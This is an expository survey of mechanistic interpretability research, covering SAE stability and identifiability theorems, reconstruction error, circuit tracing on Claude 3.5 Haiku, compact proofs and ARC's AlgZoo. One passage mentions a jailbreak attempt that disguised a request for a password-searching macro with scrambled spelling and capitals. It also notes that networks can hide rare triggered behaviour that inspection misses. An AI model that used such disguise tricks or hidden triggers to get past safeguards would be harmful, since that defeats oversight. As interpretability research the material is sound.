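Their Theorem 3.2 shows that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. It constructs a dictionary for which any encoder can be replaced by another that reconstructs the activations equally well but activates different latents for some of them. The construction is a larger version of the three-vector example. All the dictionary vectors lie in a space of only k dimensions, so different sets of k vectors can produce the same activation. A real SAE with such a dictionary would be almost useless, because with k = 40 it could cover only 40 of the 768 dimensions in Pythia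 160M's activations. The paper's abstract states that theory shows different training runs are "likely" to disagree, but this theorem shows only that a dictionary with this problem exists.

To rule out bad dictionaries, the researchers use an approximate version of the restricted isometry property that has to hold only for sets of latents that are active on some pair of real activations. Theorem 3.6 guarantees that two SAEs have nearly the same dictionaries and codes if both meet this condition and reconstruct every activation closely enough. The theorem also requires the latents to occur in varied combinations and at varied levels, and the levels to be the best possible ones for the active latents. While formalising the proof in the proof-checking language Lean, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the researchers found that their original assumption about varied levels was too weak and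 replaced it.

The approximate condition is much easier to test than the full one, but their test is too forgiving to establish it. For a set S of latents, they calculate

(1/|S|)·Σ(λᵢ − 1)²

where |S| is the number of latents and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of dot products between their dictionary vectors. An eigenvalue of zero means that some combination of the vectors cancels out completely. For e₁, e₂ and d, the eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 2, and the score is a poor 0.67. But if we add 77 vectors at right angles to these three and to one another, the score for all 80 falls to 0.025, although the original ambiguity remains. The SAEs trained on Pythia scored between 0.11 and 0.18, so these averages can't exclude a similar ambiguity.

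Reconstruction error is a bigger problem. For activations of length 1 and 40 active latents, the theorem's formula allows an error of at most about 0.007 on any activation, even if its other constants are as favourable as possible. The average squared errors on Pythia were between 0.15 and 0.18, or typical errors of about 0.4, so the theorem does not apply to these SAEs.

It did suggest changes worth trying, however. The researchers started with TopK and made three changes, one after another. They allowed negative levels, so that an SAE no longer needs separate latents for opposite directions. They added a penalty based on the isometry score. Finally, they replaced the one-step encoder with one that takes five steps, so that it can correct its first guess. All the SAEs had 4,096 latents with 40 active. Code overlap is the number of matched latents that both SAEs activate, divided by the number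 that at least one of them activates:

| Version | Dictionary similarity, artificial data | Code overlap, artificial data | Dictionary similarity, Pythia | Code overlap, Pythia | Squared error, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| With negative levels | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| With isometry penalty | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
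| With five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

On the artificial data, the final version was almost perfectly repeatable. Its typical error was about 0.03, which is above the theorem's limit, so SAEs can be stable in cases that the theorem doesn't cover. But the comparison put TopK at a disadvantage, because the artificial features could have negative levels and TopK would have needed 8,192 latents to represent both directions of 4,096 features.

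The middle rows also show the amortisation gap described earlier. Once the SAEs could use negative levels, their dictionaries were similar, but their codes still overlapped by less than half. A slower search using the same dictionaries raised the overlap to 0.914. This shows that the dictionaries nearly determined the codes, but the one-step encoders couldn't compute them.

Negative levels, the simplest change, helped most on Pythia. With them, two SAEs shared roughly 31 of their 40 active latents, compared with 23 for TopK. The penalty improved the isometry score from 0.183 to 0.114 but reduced the overlap. The more powerful five-step encoder gave the most accurate reconstructions but the least repeatable codes. On DINOv2, an image model, the penalty increased the overlap, but the five-step encoder again produced the lowest. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best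 solution for this encoder.

They state that their condition doesn't show that an SAE has recovered the truth, or that it will stay stable on other kinds of data.

### Do networks keep the variables behind their data?

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, study correctness instead, beginning with the network rather than the SAE. They assume that each input has a list of hidden variables z and that the label probabilities are softmax(W*·z), where W* is a fixed table of numbers and softmax turns any list of numbers into probabilities. Next-token prediction has this form if the tokens are the labels. The important quantity is n′, the number of independent combinations of the variables that affect the labels.

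Suppose that a network predicts the probabilities perfectly and computes them by applying a table U to an activation h(z) of m numbers. If m is at least n′, their Theorem 4.1 states that

h(z) = A·z + ν(z)

where U·A = W* and U turns ν(z) into zero. The part of the activation that affects the output is therefore a linear function of the hidden variables, however complicated the network is. The other part, ν(z), can be any function at all. This matters for SAEs, which have to rebuild the whole activation, including anything in it that the network ignores.

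If m is smaller than n′, the network can't represent all the relevant combinations, and the best solution is generally non-linear. In a test with n′ = 8, non-linear encoders predicted better than linear ones when both had fewer than eight outputs, and both were almost perfect with eight or more. Nobody knows n′ for natural language, but GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens is large enough that n′ could be far greater than 768, the number of values in a GPT-2 small activation. If so, the theorem would predict distorted variables that no linear dictionary can recover exactly.

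Even when the activation is a linear function Az of the variables z, it may mix them together. Theorem 4.4 gives conditions for separating them. Suppose that the labels depend on z only through A*·z, that at most k variables are active at a time, and that A* has a spark above 2k. Different k-sparse values of z then lead to different label probabilities, so a perfect network must give them different activations. A therefore also has a spark above 2k, and only one k-sparse z can produce each activation.

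The theorem shows that z can be recovered when A is known, but an SAE has to learn A as well. When Zhou and Klindt tried this with a standard dictionary-learning method, the correlation with the true variables was about 0.86 with one active variable and clearly lower with more. They were more successful at making single neurons correspond to single variables, but the theorem behind that result requires exactly as many neurons as variables, nonnegative activations, and a preference for small activations.

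Most of these assumptions concern z, so researchers can't check them on a language model. The paper also tests an indirect prediction, that more interpretable neurons are more likely to have a counterpart in another network. This held on average in all twelve comparisons between image models, and more weakly for language models. The result is evidence that some units recur across networks, but networks can share a convenient way of organising data that differs from the process that produced the data. Zhou and Klindt consider the largest gap in their theory to be whether a true sparse process exists, which they call "perhaps a philosophical question".

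### What the best dictionary contains

For a recovery theorem to apply to an SAE, the true features also have to be the best solution to its training objective. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that they are the only best solution when features are so rare that an activation almost never contains more than one, the SAE has one latent per feature, and no two feature vectors point in even slightly similar directions. These conditions rule out most of what makes features hard to recover. At most 2n vectors in n dimensions can meet the last condition, which would limit GPT-2 small to 1,536 features. SAEs for language models also usually have dozens of latents active at once, rather than one.

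In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) asks what any optimal dictionary must look like, without assuming anything about how the data arose. The objective is the usual squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the latents' activation levels, and the theory ignores the encoder's limits. One consequence is that an optimal dictionary can't contain a latent that is active only when another one is.

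Suppose a network represents every dog with e₁ and adds e₂ if the dog is a labrador. A dictionary of e₁ and e₂ describes this exactly, and the levels for a labrador add up to 2. A dictionary of e₁ and d, the unit vector along e₁ + e₂, is just as accurate, but it represents a labrador with d alone, at a level of 1.41. The second dictionary has the lower penalty, so training should favour it every time. Its latent for e₁ then responds to all dogs except labradors, and someone reading the SAE would wrongly conclude that the network has no general concept of a dog.

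To check Dorrell's condition for a pair of latents, we subtract the average from one latent's levels and rescale them so that the lowest is −1. If c is the cosine similarity between the two dictionary vectors, −c must lie within the range of the rescaled levels on inputs where the other latent is off. When "dog" is off, "labrador" is always at its lowest level, so the range is the single point −1. The condition then requires c = 1, which means the two vectors are the same. Independent features meet the condition easily, because each still varies over its full range while the other is off.

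If a dictionary is too small to include "labrador", its "dog" vector tilts towards the missing feature, which reduces the average error but misrepresents both features. But a missing feature that varies independently of the others can stay in the error without distorting them. A large enough dictionary can minimize the objective by listing the data, with a separate vector for every direction in which the data lie.

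Unlike most of the assumptions above, these conditions can be tested on a real SAE. Dorrell examined one trained on GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents on text like its training data. There were also none on English Wikipedia, but some appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. Violations became more common when the SAE was applied to layers further from its own. Researchers can therefore use the test to detect when an SAE doesn't suit their data. But the test would pass a dictionary with "labradors" and "all other dogs" and fail one that correctly listed "dogs" and "labradors".

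## How much of a language model do current methods leave unexplained?

An SAE can pass Dorrell's test and still leave out much of each activation. Researchers have measured this remainder in several ways, and the same method can leave little unexplained by one measure and a great deal by another.

### The part of an activation that SAEs miss

The simplest measure is the share of variance unexplained, which is 1 minus the explained variance. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked what this missing part consists of. For each activation x, they computed the error

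e(x) = x − SAE(x)

and looked for the single table of numbers B that makes B·x as close as possible to e(x) across many activations. They called B·x the linear error and the rest the nonlinear error.

The split is useful because the two parts probably have different causes. Suppose a network stores a feature in its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and the SAE has no latent for it. The SAE then misses the part of the activation along that direction, which is a linear function of the activation. Features that an SAE has not learned yet should therefore appear mostly as linear error. Nonlinear error has to come from something else, such as encoder mistakes or structure that isn't a sum of fixed directions.

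For SAEs trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, B·x accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. The proportion was lower for larger dictionaries, as we would expect if they had learned more of the missing features. But in the middle layers of two Gemma models, when the number of active latents was fixed, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude, so all of the improvement came from the linear part. The nonlinear error in those layers did fall when more latents could be active, and in other layers it seemed to fall somewhat as dictionaries grew.

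Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error affect the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the predictions recovered roughly in proportion to the size of that part. When they used a slower search with the same dictionary, the total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5% but the nonlinear error hardly changed, so the amortisation gap can't explain much of it. They also trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the linear error, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. These differences are small, so they only weakly support the idea that the nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features than the linear error.

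### Would a large enough dictionary remove the error?

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of SAEs trained on one layer of a GPT-4-series model. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) gives it as

L(n, k) = A(k)·n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

where n is the number of latents and k is the number active at once. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but B(k) does not. Gao and colleagues began with a formula that had no B(k), and added it when results from a wider range of dictionary sizes showed the error levelling off.

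This floor describes trained SAEs and is not a theorem, since a big enough dictionary could still act as a lookup table. The formula suggests that the error of the kind of SAEs people train approaches a value above zero.

More recent results come from cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to several layers. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained them on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. The best design had 32,768 latents per layer, with 360 active per token across the whole model, and left 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. When every layer had the same number of active latents, the unexplained share was 5% to 12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last.

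Doubling the number of latents reduced the unexplained share by about 11%, so that 27% would become about 24%. At that rate, halving the share would take roughly 76 times as many latents, and cutting it from 27% to 1% would take about 30 doublings. Doubling the number of latents active per token reduced the share by about 9%. At that rate, halving it would take more than 70,000 active latents per token instead of 360, which is too many for anyone to read. Zhuo and colleagues fitted these trends without a floor below which the unexplained share can't fall, but their dictionaries differed in size by only a factor of four, which is too narrow a range to rule one out.

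A falling error also doesn't always mean that an SAE has found new features. If a network arranges the days of the week in a circle, an SAE can improve its reconstruction by placing more dictionary vectors around the same circle. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) analyses when this happens. It depends on how quickly extra latents reduce the error on a curved feature, compared with how quickly frequency drops from the most common features to the rarest. If the error falls quickly enough, most extra latents go to new features. Otherwise, they can go to common curved features that the SAE already represents.

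Nobody has shown that adding latents brings the error to zero at a usable sparsity, and the best available evidence suggests that it doesn't.

### What the errors cost in predictions

A small error in a reconstructed activation might ruin a prediction, and a large one might not matter. Researchers therefore insert the reconstruction into the model and measure the model's cross-entropy loss, which is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that came next. If the loss rises by 0.42, the correct tokens typically receive about a third less probability.

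It is hard to tell from the loss alone whether such a rise is serious, so researchers also check how far into its training the original model had the same loss. Bushnaq and colleagues note that, by this measure, inserting an SAE with 16 million latents at a single layer of GPT-4 gave a model about as good as one trained with 10% of the computing power. Such a percentage makes the output seem worse than it usually is, because loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later. But companies pay a great deal for the small improvements late in training, and an explanation that omits them is missing some of what makes the model good.

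### How circuit tracing works

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried to explain how a whole model arrives at a particular prediction. They studied an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The largest cross-layer transcoder trained on the research model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one trained on Haiku had 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

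The transcoder can then replace every MLP, which gives a full replacement model. Each layer now receives the output of the earlier substitutes, so their errors accumulate, and the transcoder receives activations unlike those it was trained on. For the 18-layer model, the full replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues measured that figure only on prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, to exclude trivial cases. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens. But two models can agree on the most likely token and disagree about all the others. The figure also applies only to the research model, not to Haiku.

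Because the full replacement is wrong so often, the researchers used a local replacement model to explain individual prompts. They built it by running the original model on one prompt and recording three things.

The local model copies the original model's attention patterns instead of computing them. These patterns determine how much each position in the text takes from each earlier position. The local model also copies the numbers the original uses to rescale its activations. With both fixed, the latents affect one another only through multiplication by constants and addition, so the input to each latent is a sum of separate contributions that researchers can list.

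The third is the transcoder's error at every layer and token position. The local model adds it back:

MLP output = transcoder output + error

If the MLP produced 10 and the transcoder produced 7, the error is 3, and adding it brings the total back to 10. The local model therefore matches the original exactly on this prompt. It would also match if the transcoder had learned nothing and always produced 0, because the error would then be 10. Researchers have to run the original model on each new prompt to find the new errors, so they can't use the local model to predict what the original will do on text the original hasn't processed.

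The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active latents, the errors and the possible next tokens, and its connections show how much each node contributes to later ones. Error nodes have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so a researcher who traces a prediction back to an error node can't trace it any further.

### What the graph scores count

Two scores measure how much a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's incoming influence that does not come from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that matter more for the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node.

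The replacement score is usually much lower because errors can enter a path at every step. Suppose every node receives 90% of its influence from latents or tokens. The share of influence that reaches the output from the prompt without passing through an error is then 81% (0.9²) if the path contains one latent and 59% (0.9⁵) if it contains four.

Zhuo and colleagues' best transcoder for Qwen3-8B had an average completeness score of 0.902 and a replacement score of 0.617 on 100 prompts. For smaller models, *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement scores of about 0.8. Ameisen and colleagues compared a cross-layer transcoder with ordinary per-layer transcoders on one prompt in the 18-layer model. Completeness was almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78, but the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. Paths through a cross-layer transcoder are generally shorter, which makes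 them easier to follow and leaves fewer places for errors to enter. However, this also means that a cross-layer transcoder can score higher by using the kind of shortcut that makes some of them unfaithful.

A high score also doesn't show that anyone understands the graph. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that a graph built from all of a model's own MLP neurons has a replacement score of 1.0, because nothing is left over. Allowing more active latents can raise the score too. In Zhuo and colleagues' comparison, the transcoder with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score, apparently because it used 452 latents per token and the others used 360 or fewer.

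Graphs small enough to read leave out more. A full graph can have millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the less important nodes and count them as errors. One graph's completeness score fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55.

Neither score penalises a graph for failing to explain attention, because the local model takes the attention patterns as given. Even a perfect replacement score would leave those patterns unexplained. For example, when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats the word "Aunt", the graph shows that Haiku predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It does not show why the model attended to the earlier mention, which is the interesting part. Similarly, when a multiple-choice question asks for the year in which the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to latents that mark B as the correct option, but does not show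 why the model chose 1945. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases like these their graphs are "essentially useless".

### Decomposing the weights, and errors that pass between layers

Bushnaq and colleagues' method of splitting a model's weights into simple pieces also works on attention layers. For every token, it gives each piece an importance between 0 and 1. Training weakens the less important pieces by varying amounts, sometimes at random and sometimes in the way that most harms the predictions, so that the predictions don't depend on them. It also penalises using many pieces and having pieces that are important too often.

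In the four-layer model, one pair of pieces made several attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) attend to recent tokens. Deleting one piece of this pair greatly reduced attention to those tokens, while deleting most other pieces of the same kind had little effect. Circuit tracing would have taken this attention as given, without explaining it.

The unexplained part is still substantial. With all the pieces kept and only the small leftover part of the weights removed, the model was as good as the original had been after 82% of its training. When the researchers kept only the pieces with an importance above zero for each token, that figure fell to about 12%. They also trained versions that differed eightfold in the number of available pieces, but each used between 6,500 and 7,000 and had about the same accuracy. This is reassuring, since transcoders tend to fill a larger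 dictionary by splitting latents, but it also means that a larger decomposition won't automatically explain more.

They then compared the method with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once. With the same number of active parts, the pieces raised the loss less than transcoders trained in the usual way. But the comparison was unfair, because transcoders are usually trained to match each layer's output, while the pieces had been trained to preserve the model's final predictions. So the researchers trained new transcoders to preserve the final predictions too.

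This required a choice about what each transcoder should receive. It could get the exact input that the original model would have produced at that layer, or an input that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The researchers trained transcoders both ways and tested each kind both ways. The table shows how much the loss rose:

| Substitute for the MLPs | Tested on exact inputs | Tested on inputs with earlier errors |
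|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on exact inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on inputs with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| Pieces of the original weights | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

A rise of 3 means that the correct token typically gets about a twentieth of its former probability.

Suppose the first transcoder produces 8 where the MLP would have produced 10. A second transcoder that always receives this 8 in training can learn to respond as if it were 10, so the final prediction is correct. If it later receives the correct value of 10, it responds too strongly. A transcoder trained only on exact inputs never learns to correct an 8. Besides imitating the MLPs, the transcoders in the second row had therefore learned to compensate for one another's mistakes, which the original MLPs do not do.

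The pieces behave more consistently because they come from the original weights and training exposed them to many different partial removals. But the best transcoders raised the loss less than the pieces did when researchers tested the transcoders the way they had been trained. Transcoders trained to replace one MLP at a time raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 when used alone, but by 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were used together. A low loss for a single replaced layer is therefore weak evidence of how much of the whole model a method explains.

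### Rewriting a layer in words

All of these substitutes are still numerical. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether the descriptions people attach to latents contain enough information to replace the latents.

The researchers trained a transcoder with 32,768 latents, 32 of them active at a time, on one MLP in Pythia 160M. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each latent from examples of text that activated it. Another language model, Llama 3 8B, used the description to rate from 0 to 10 how active the latent should be on the last token of a piece of text. The researchers replaced the transcoder's activation levels with these predictions but kept its dictionary vectors, so even a perfect result would have put only half of the transcoder into words.

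Replacing the MLP with the transcoder had already reduced the model's performance to that of Pythia after about 25% of its training. Using the predicted levels reduced it further, to the equivalent of 10% to 15%. Switching off every latent had about the same effect, so by this measure the descriptions contributed almost nothing. A similar test with an SAE produced much the same result.

The main problem was false positives. Even if the predictor correctly identified 99% of the inactive latents, it would wrongly activate more than 300 of them for each token, about ten times as many as should be active. It actually identified only about 80%, which would mean more than 6,000 false positives per token. Paulo and Belrose reduced them by adjusting the predictions so that each latent was active about as often as it should be. Without this adjustment, the model was hardly better than one that had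 barely been trained, but the adjustment also switched off many latents that the predictor had correctly identified as active.

The result depends partly on the predictor and the adjustment. A stronger model than Llama 3 8B might make better use of the same descriptions, and a version of the adjustment that used the true distribution of activation levels did better than switching the latents off. But the experiment exposes a weakness in the usual interpretability tests, which check one latent at a time on a few dozen texts. A description that is right 80% of the time looks good on such a test, but descriptions that accurate are far too vague for predicting all 32,768 latents on the same token.

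### What partial explanations have made possible

An explanation with large gaps can still make a correct prediction about the part it covers. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku answers "36+59=", and their graph showed two main kinds of calculation running side by side. One used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. The other estimated the sum at around 92, and together they gave 95.

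If this is right, disrupting the calculation with the final digits should change the last digit of the answer but not its approximate size. The researchers tested this on Haiku itself, not on the replacement model. When they reversed the effect of the latents that represent a final digit of 6, Haiku confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. When they disrupted the latents for the approximate size of the numbers, the calculation with the final digits did not change.

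The explanation was less precise than this result suggests. By the same logic, disrupting the latents for the 9 should have produced a number ending in 2, because 6 plus 6 is 12, but Haiku answered 91. The graph correctly showed which part of the answer would change, but not what it would change to. More generally, predictions from these graphs were reasonably good a few layers after an intervention and much worse many layers later.

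This kind of evidence can support a claim that a mechanism exists, because an experiment can confirm the mechanism whatever else the model is doing, but it can't support a claim that nothing else is there. In another case, someone asked Haiku to write a macro that searches for passwords, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and Haiku refused. The graph contained latents related to refusal, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how the model had detected that the request was harmful.

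## Can an explanation be complete and simpler than the network?

The unexplained parts in the previous section might only reflect the limits of current methods. But *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) gives a reason to think that explanations much simpler than the network will always have some error, however good the methods become.

### Why a much shorter description must be wrong somewhere

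Rao measures the simplicity of a function f by its Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. A table of a million zeros has very low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A table of a million random bits almost certainly has a complexity of about a million, because no program much shorter than the table can print it.

The complexity gap theorem concerns a network f and an explanation g that predicts the network's outputs. If

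K(g) < K(f) − c

for a certain constant c, then g and f give different outputs on at least one input. The proof is short. If g matched f on every input, they would be the same function. The shortest program for g would then compute f as well, so K(f) could not be greater than K(g).

This is true, but it follows almost immediately from the definition of K(f), and it doesn't show how many inputs the explanation gets wrong. For example, a network could correctly classify every number with 1,000 binary digits as even or odd except one, whose digits have no pattern. An exact description has to include that number, which takes about 1,000 bits. The rule for telling even from odd is much shorter and fails on one input out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

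A random yes-or-no function is the opposite case, since a short explanation can do little better than guess. Rao's proof shows that an explanation up to about 18% as long as the function's full table of answers is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao claims this for any explanation noticeably shorter than the table, which is too strong. An explanation that stores 60% of the table and guesses the rest is wrong on only about 20% of the inputs. Trained networks presumably lie between these two cases, and the theorem doesn't show where.

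Rao's result also doesn't show how large the errors are. Its lower bound on the worst error is the smallest possible change to a single output. If the output is yes or no, that change makes the answer completely wrong. But a probability can change by as little as we like, so the bound is zero for networks with continuous outputs.

K(f) is also unknown for real networks. It can't be much greater than the size of the weights, but it could be far smaller, and no algorithm can calculate it for every function. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, and automatically converted what the networks had learned into Python code. This worked on 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, so readable code can sometimes do exactly what a network learned to do. In other cases the obvious short description is wrong.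 The forum post *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* describes a small transformer trained to follow a hidden labelling rule. The solvers worked out how the network labels its inputs, but argued that it had never learned the rule.

Finally, a description's length in bits is a poor guide to how easily a person can understand it. If a short script generates a network's training data, then the script, the training code and the random seed together determine every weight. They may take up only a few kilobytes, but they don't explain how the trained network works. Comments make a program longer but easier to understand. An explanation could therefore be complete and easier to understand than the network without being shorter.

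### What an average hides

How much an error matters depends on which inputs it affects, and average scores don't show this. Suppose that a network's outputs usually have a size of 1, but that on one input in a million it adds an output of size 10. Variance depends on squared size, so the addition contributes

10² × 0.000001 = 0.0001

to an average that is otherwise about 1. An explanation that misses this behaviour altogether loses about 0.0001 of explained variance. If its score would otherwise have been 0.9000, it is now 0.8999. The best cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B leaves 27% of the variance unexplained, which is 2,700 times as much. SAE training tends to lose rare features for the same reason.

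Testing the explanation on more inputs helps only if the test is very large. A sample of 100,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of missing the rare case. But a service that handles a billion inputs a day would receive it about a thousand times daily, and anyone who knew what triggers it could trigger it at will.

The trading firm Jane Street published a neural network as a puzzle, along with all of its weights. According to the firm's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network*, the network outputs 0 for almost every input. "It always outputs 0" is a very short explanation with nearly perfect accuracy, but it misses the rare exceptions that solvers need to find. Cryptographic results also imply, under standard assumptions, that networks can have hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection would find.

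### Using an explanation to prove something

An explanation can support a proof that covers every input, so that it doesn't depend on a sample. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 small transformers whose task was to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, and the transformers answered 99.92% of them correctly on average.

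The researchers' explanation was that the attention layer pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies whatever it attends to. They used different amounts of this explanation to write 102 kinds of proof that a transformer's accuracy is at least a certain value. They judged each proof by how much calculation it takes and how close the guaranteed accuracy comes to the true one:

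| Proof | Approximate calculations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only simple inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also simplify how the parts combine | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Simplify further | 2 million | 28.3% |

The second proof works because attention takes a weighted average. To show that a transformer is right about 9, 2, 5, 3, it is enough to check inputs that end in 3 and contain only 9s, 3s and one of the other two numbers. If neither the 2 nor the 5 can cause a mistake by itself, a mixture of them can't either. This reduces the calculation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

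Proofs that take less computation give much weaker guarantees, because a proof has to assume that everything the explanation leaves out does as much harm as possible. A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but in the worst case they add up to 1. In these transformers, one pattern in the attention weights was about 620 times as strong as the next, so ignoring the rest made little difference in practice. But when the researchers separately simplified the three tables of weights that produce the pattern, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, an explanation could describe everything that looks like a mechanism and still not be enough to prove that the network works.

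Some evidence also suggests that more accurate explanations score better under this method. Proofs of the same length gave better guarantees when the main attention pattern was more dominant, which made the explanation closer to the truth, though the relationship was loose. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs as a way to measure accuracy and simplicity together.

Gross and colleagues had to write their proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build one automatically from a crosscoder, which is like an SAE but uses a single set of latents to rebuild the activations of many layers. The proof limits the error after each layer with the formula

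new error ≤ K × old error + error added by this layer

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 3 and each layer adds 0.01, the limit after four layers is 0.40, but after ten it is about 295. For a language model with 33 million parameters, the paper obtained a meaningful guarantee for individual MLPs but not for the whole model.

Part of the error arises because the proof uses only the strongest latent at each neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest latent supplied about 30% of the total. Adding a training penalty raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, so training can make explanations easier to use in proofs.

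### Guarantees for a small region

A guarantee is easier to get for inputs close to a particular example. If a function's slope is never more than 10, then within 0.001 of any point its value can't change by more than 0.01, so a single number describes it well there. Rao argues that local explanations can be much simpler than global ones.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) applied this idea to SAEs and transcoders. They took the activations at one layer for a sentence and slightly reworded versions of it, and considered the whole region between those activations. They then used verification software to calculate an upper limit on the substitute's error anywhere in the region. For an SAE on layer 1 of GPT-2, no number in the activation could be off by more than 1 for a typical sentence. But the activations also varied by about that much within the region,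 so an error at the limit could be as large as the differences the SAE is supposed to describe.

The limits were higher in later layers, but so were the errors the researchers actually found, so the increase was not just a weakness of the software. Training an SAE to reduce the limit lowered it by about 90%. These guarantees cover one layer at a time because the software can't yet handle a full language model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives similar guarantees about attention, such as whether the most attended tokens stay the same throughout a region.

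### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

Circuits offer another kind of simplicity, because they explain a network's behaviour with only some of its parts. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show with a toy example that "smallest circuit" can mean several things. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that can each be 0 or 1, and a network with these six components:

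v₁ = x₂, v₂ = x₁, v₃ = x₁, v₄ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = 0

The network combines all six with XOR. The two copies of x₁ cancel, and so do v₄ and v₅, which leaves x₂ as the output.

The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} also outputs x₂, and removing any one component breaks it. But it is not as small as possible, because removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which works alone. The circuit {v₂, v₄} has no smaller part that works, but it is still twice the size of {v₁}.

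The weakest standard, which Federico Adolfi and colleagues introduced in 2025, only requires a circuit to contain at least one component that it can't do without. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} qualifies. To find such a circuit, we can start with one that fails and add components one at a time until we have the whole network, which works. At some point, adding a single component must make the circuit work, and the circuit at that point meets the standard. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in about 14 tests for a network with 10,000 components. Making sure that no single component can be removed may take up to about 100 million tests. Adolfi and colleagues proved that many versions of the search for the smallest circuit are intractable in the worst case, even for simple networks, and that accepting an approximate answer often doesn't help.

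As with dictionary learning, we can infer little about a typical trained network from the worst case. But even a faster search for the smallest circuit could return an incomplete explanation. In the toy network, {v₁} is the smallest circuit and gives the right output for every input, yet it leaves out five of the six components. Someone who knew only {v₁} would not expect deleting v₂ to change the network's output. A complete explanation would have to mention that the other components cancel, so it would be longer than the smallest circuit.

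### Can anyone fully explain a very small network?

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The largest network that ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. The next larger one that they studied in depth has 432, and they haven't fully explained it.

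ARC defines an explanation as a way to estimate how well a network performs by reasoning from its weights instead of testing it on examples. To decide whether an explanation is complete, ARC adds up how surprising the facts it relies on are, in bits. The sign of a weight counts as one bit, because it could have been positive or negative. Two numbers agreeing to within one part in 2,048 counts as 11 bits. The explanation is complete if the total is no greater than the amount of selection that training did to produce the network.

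The networks that ARC has studied longest read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest. The smallest has 10 parameters and handles lists of two. Its explanation takes 40 bits, with 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for comparisons between them, and 22 for two near-equalities. The 10 weights take up 320 bits at 32 bits each, so the explanation is far simpler than the network. The explanation correctly predicts that the network makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists. This doesn't conflict with Rao's theorem, because the explanation shows why the network is accurate without reproducing every output.

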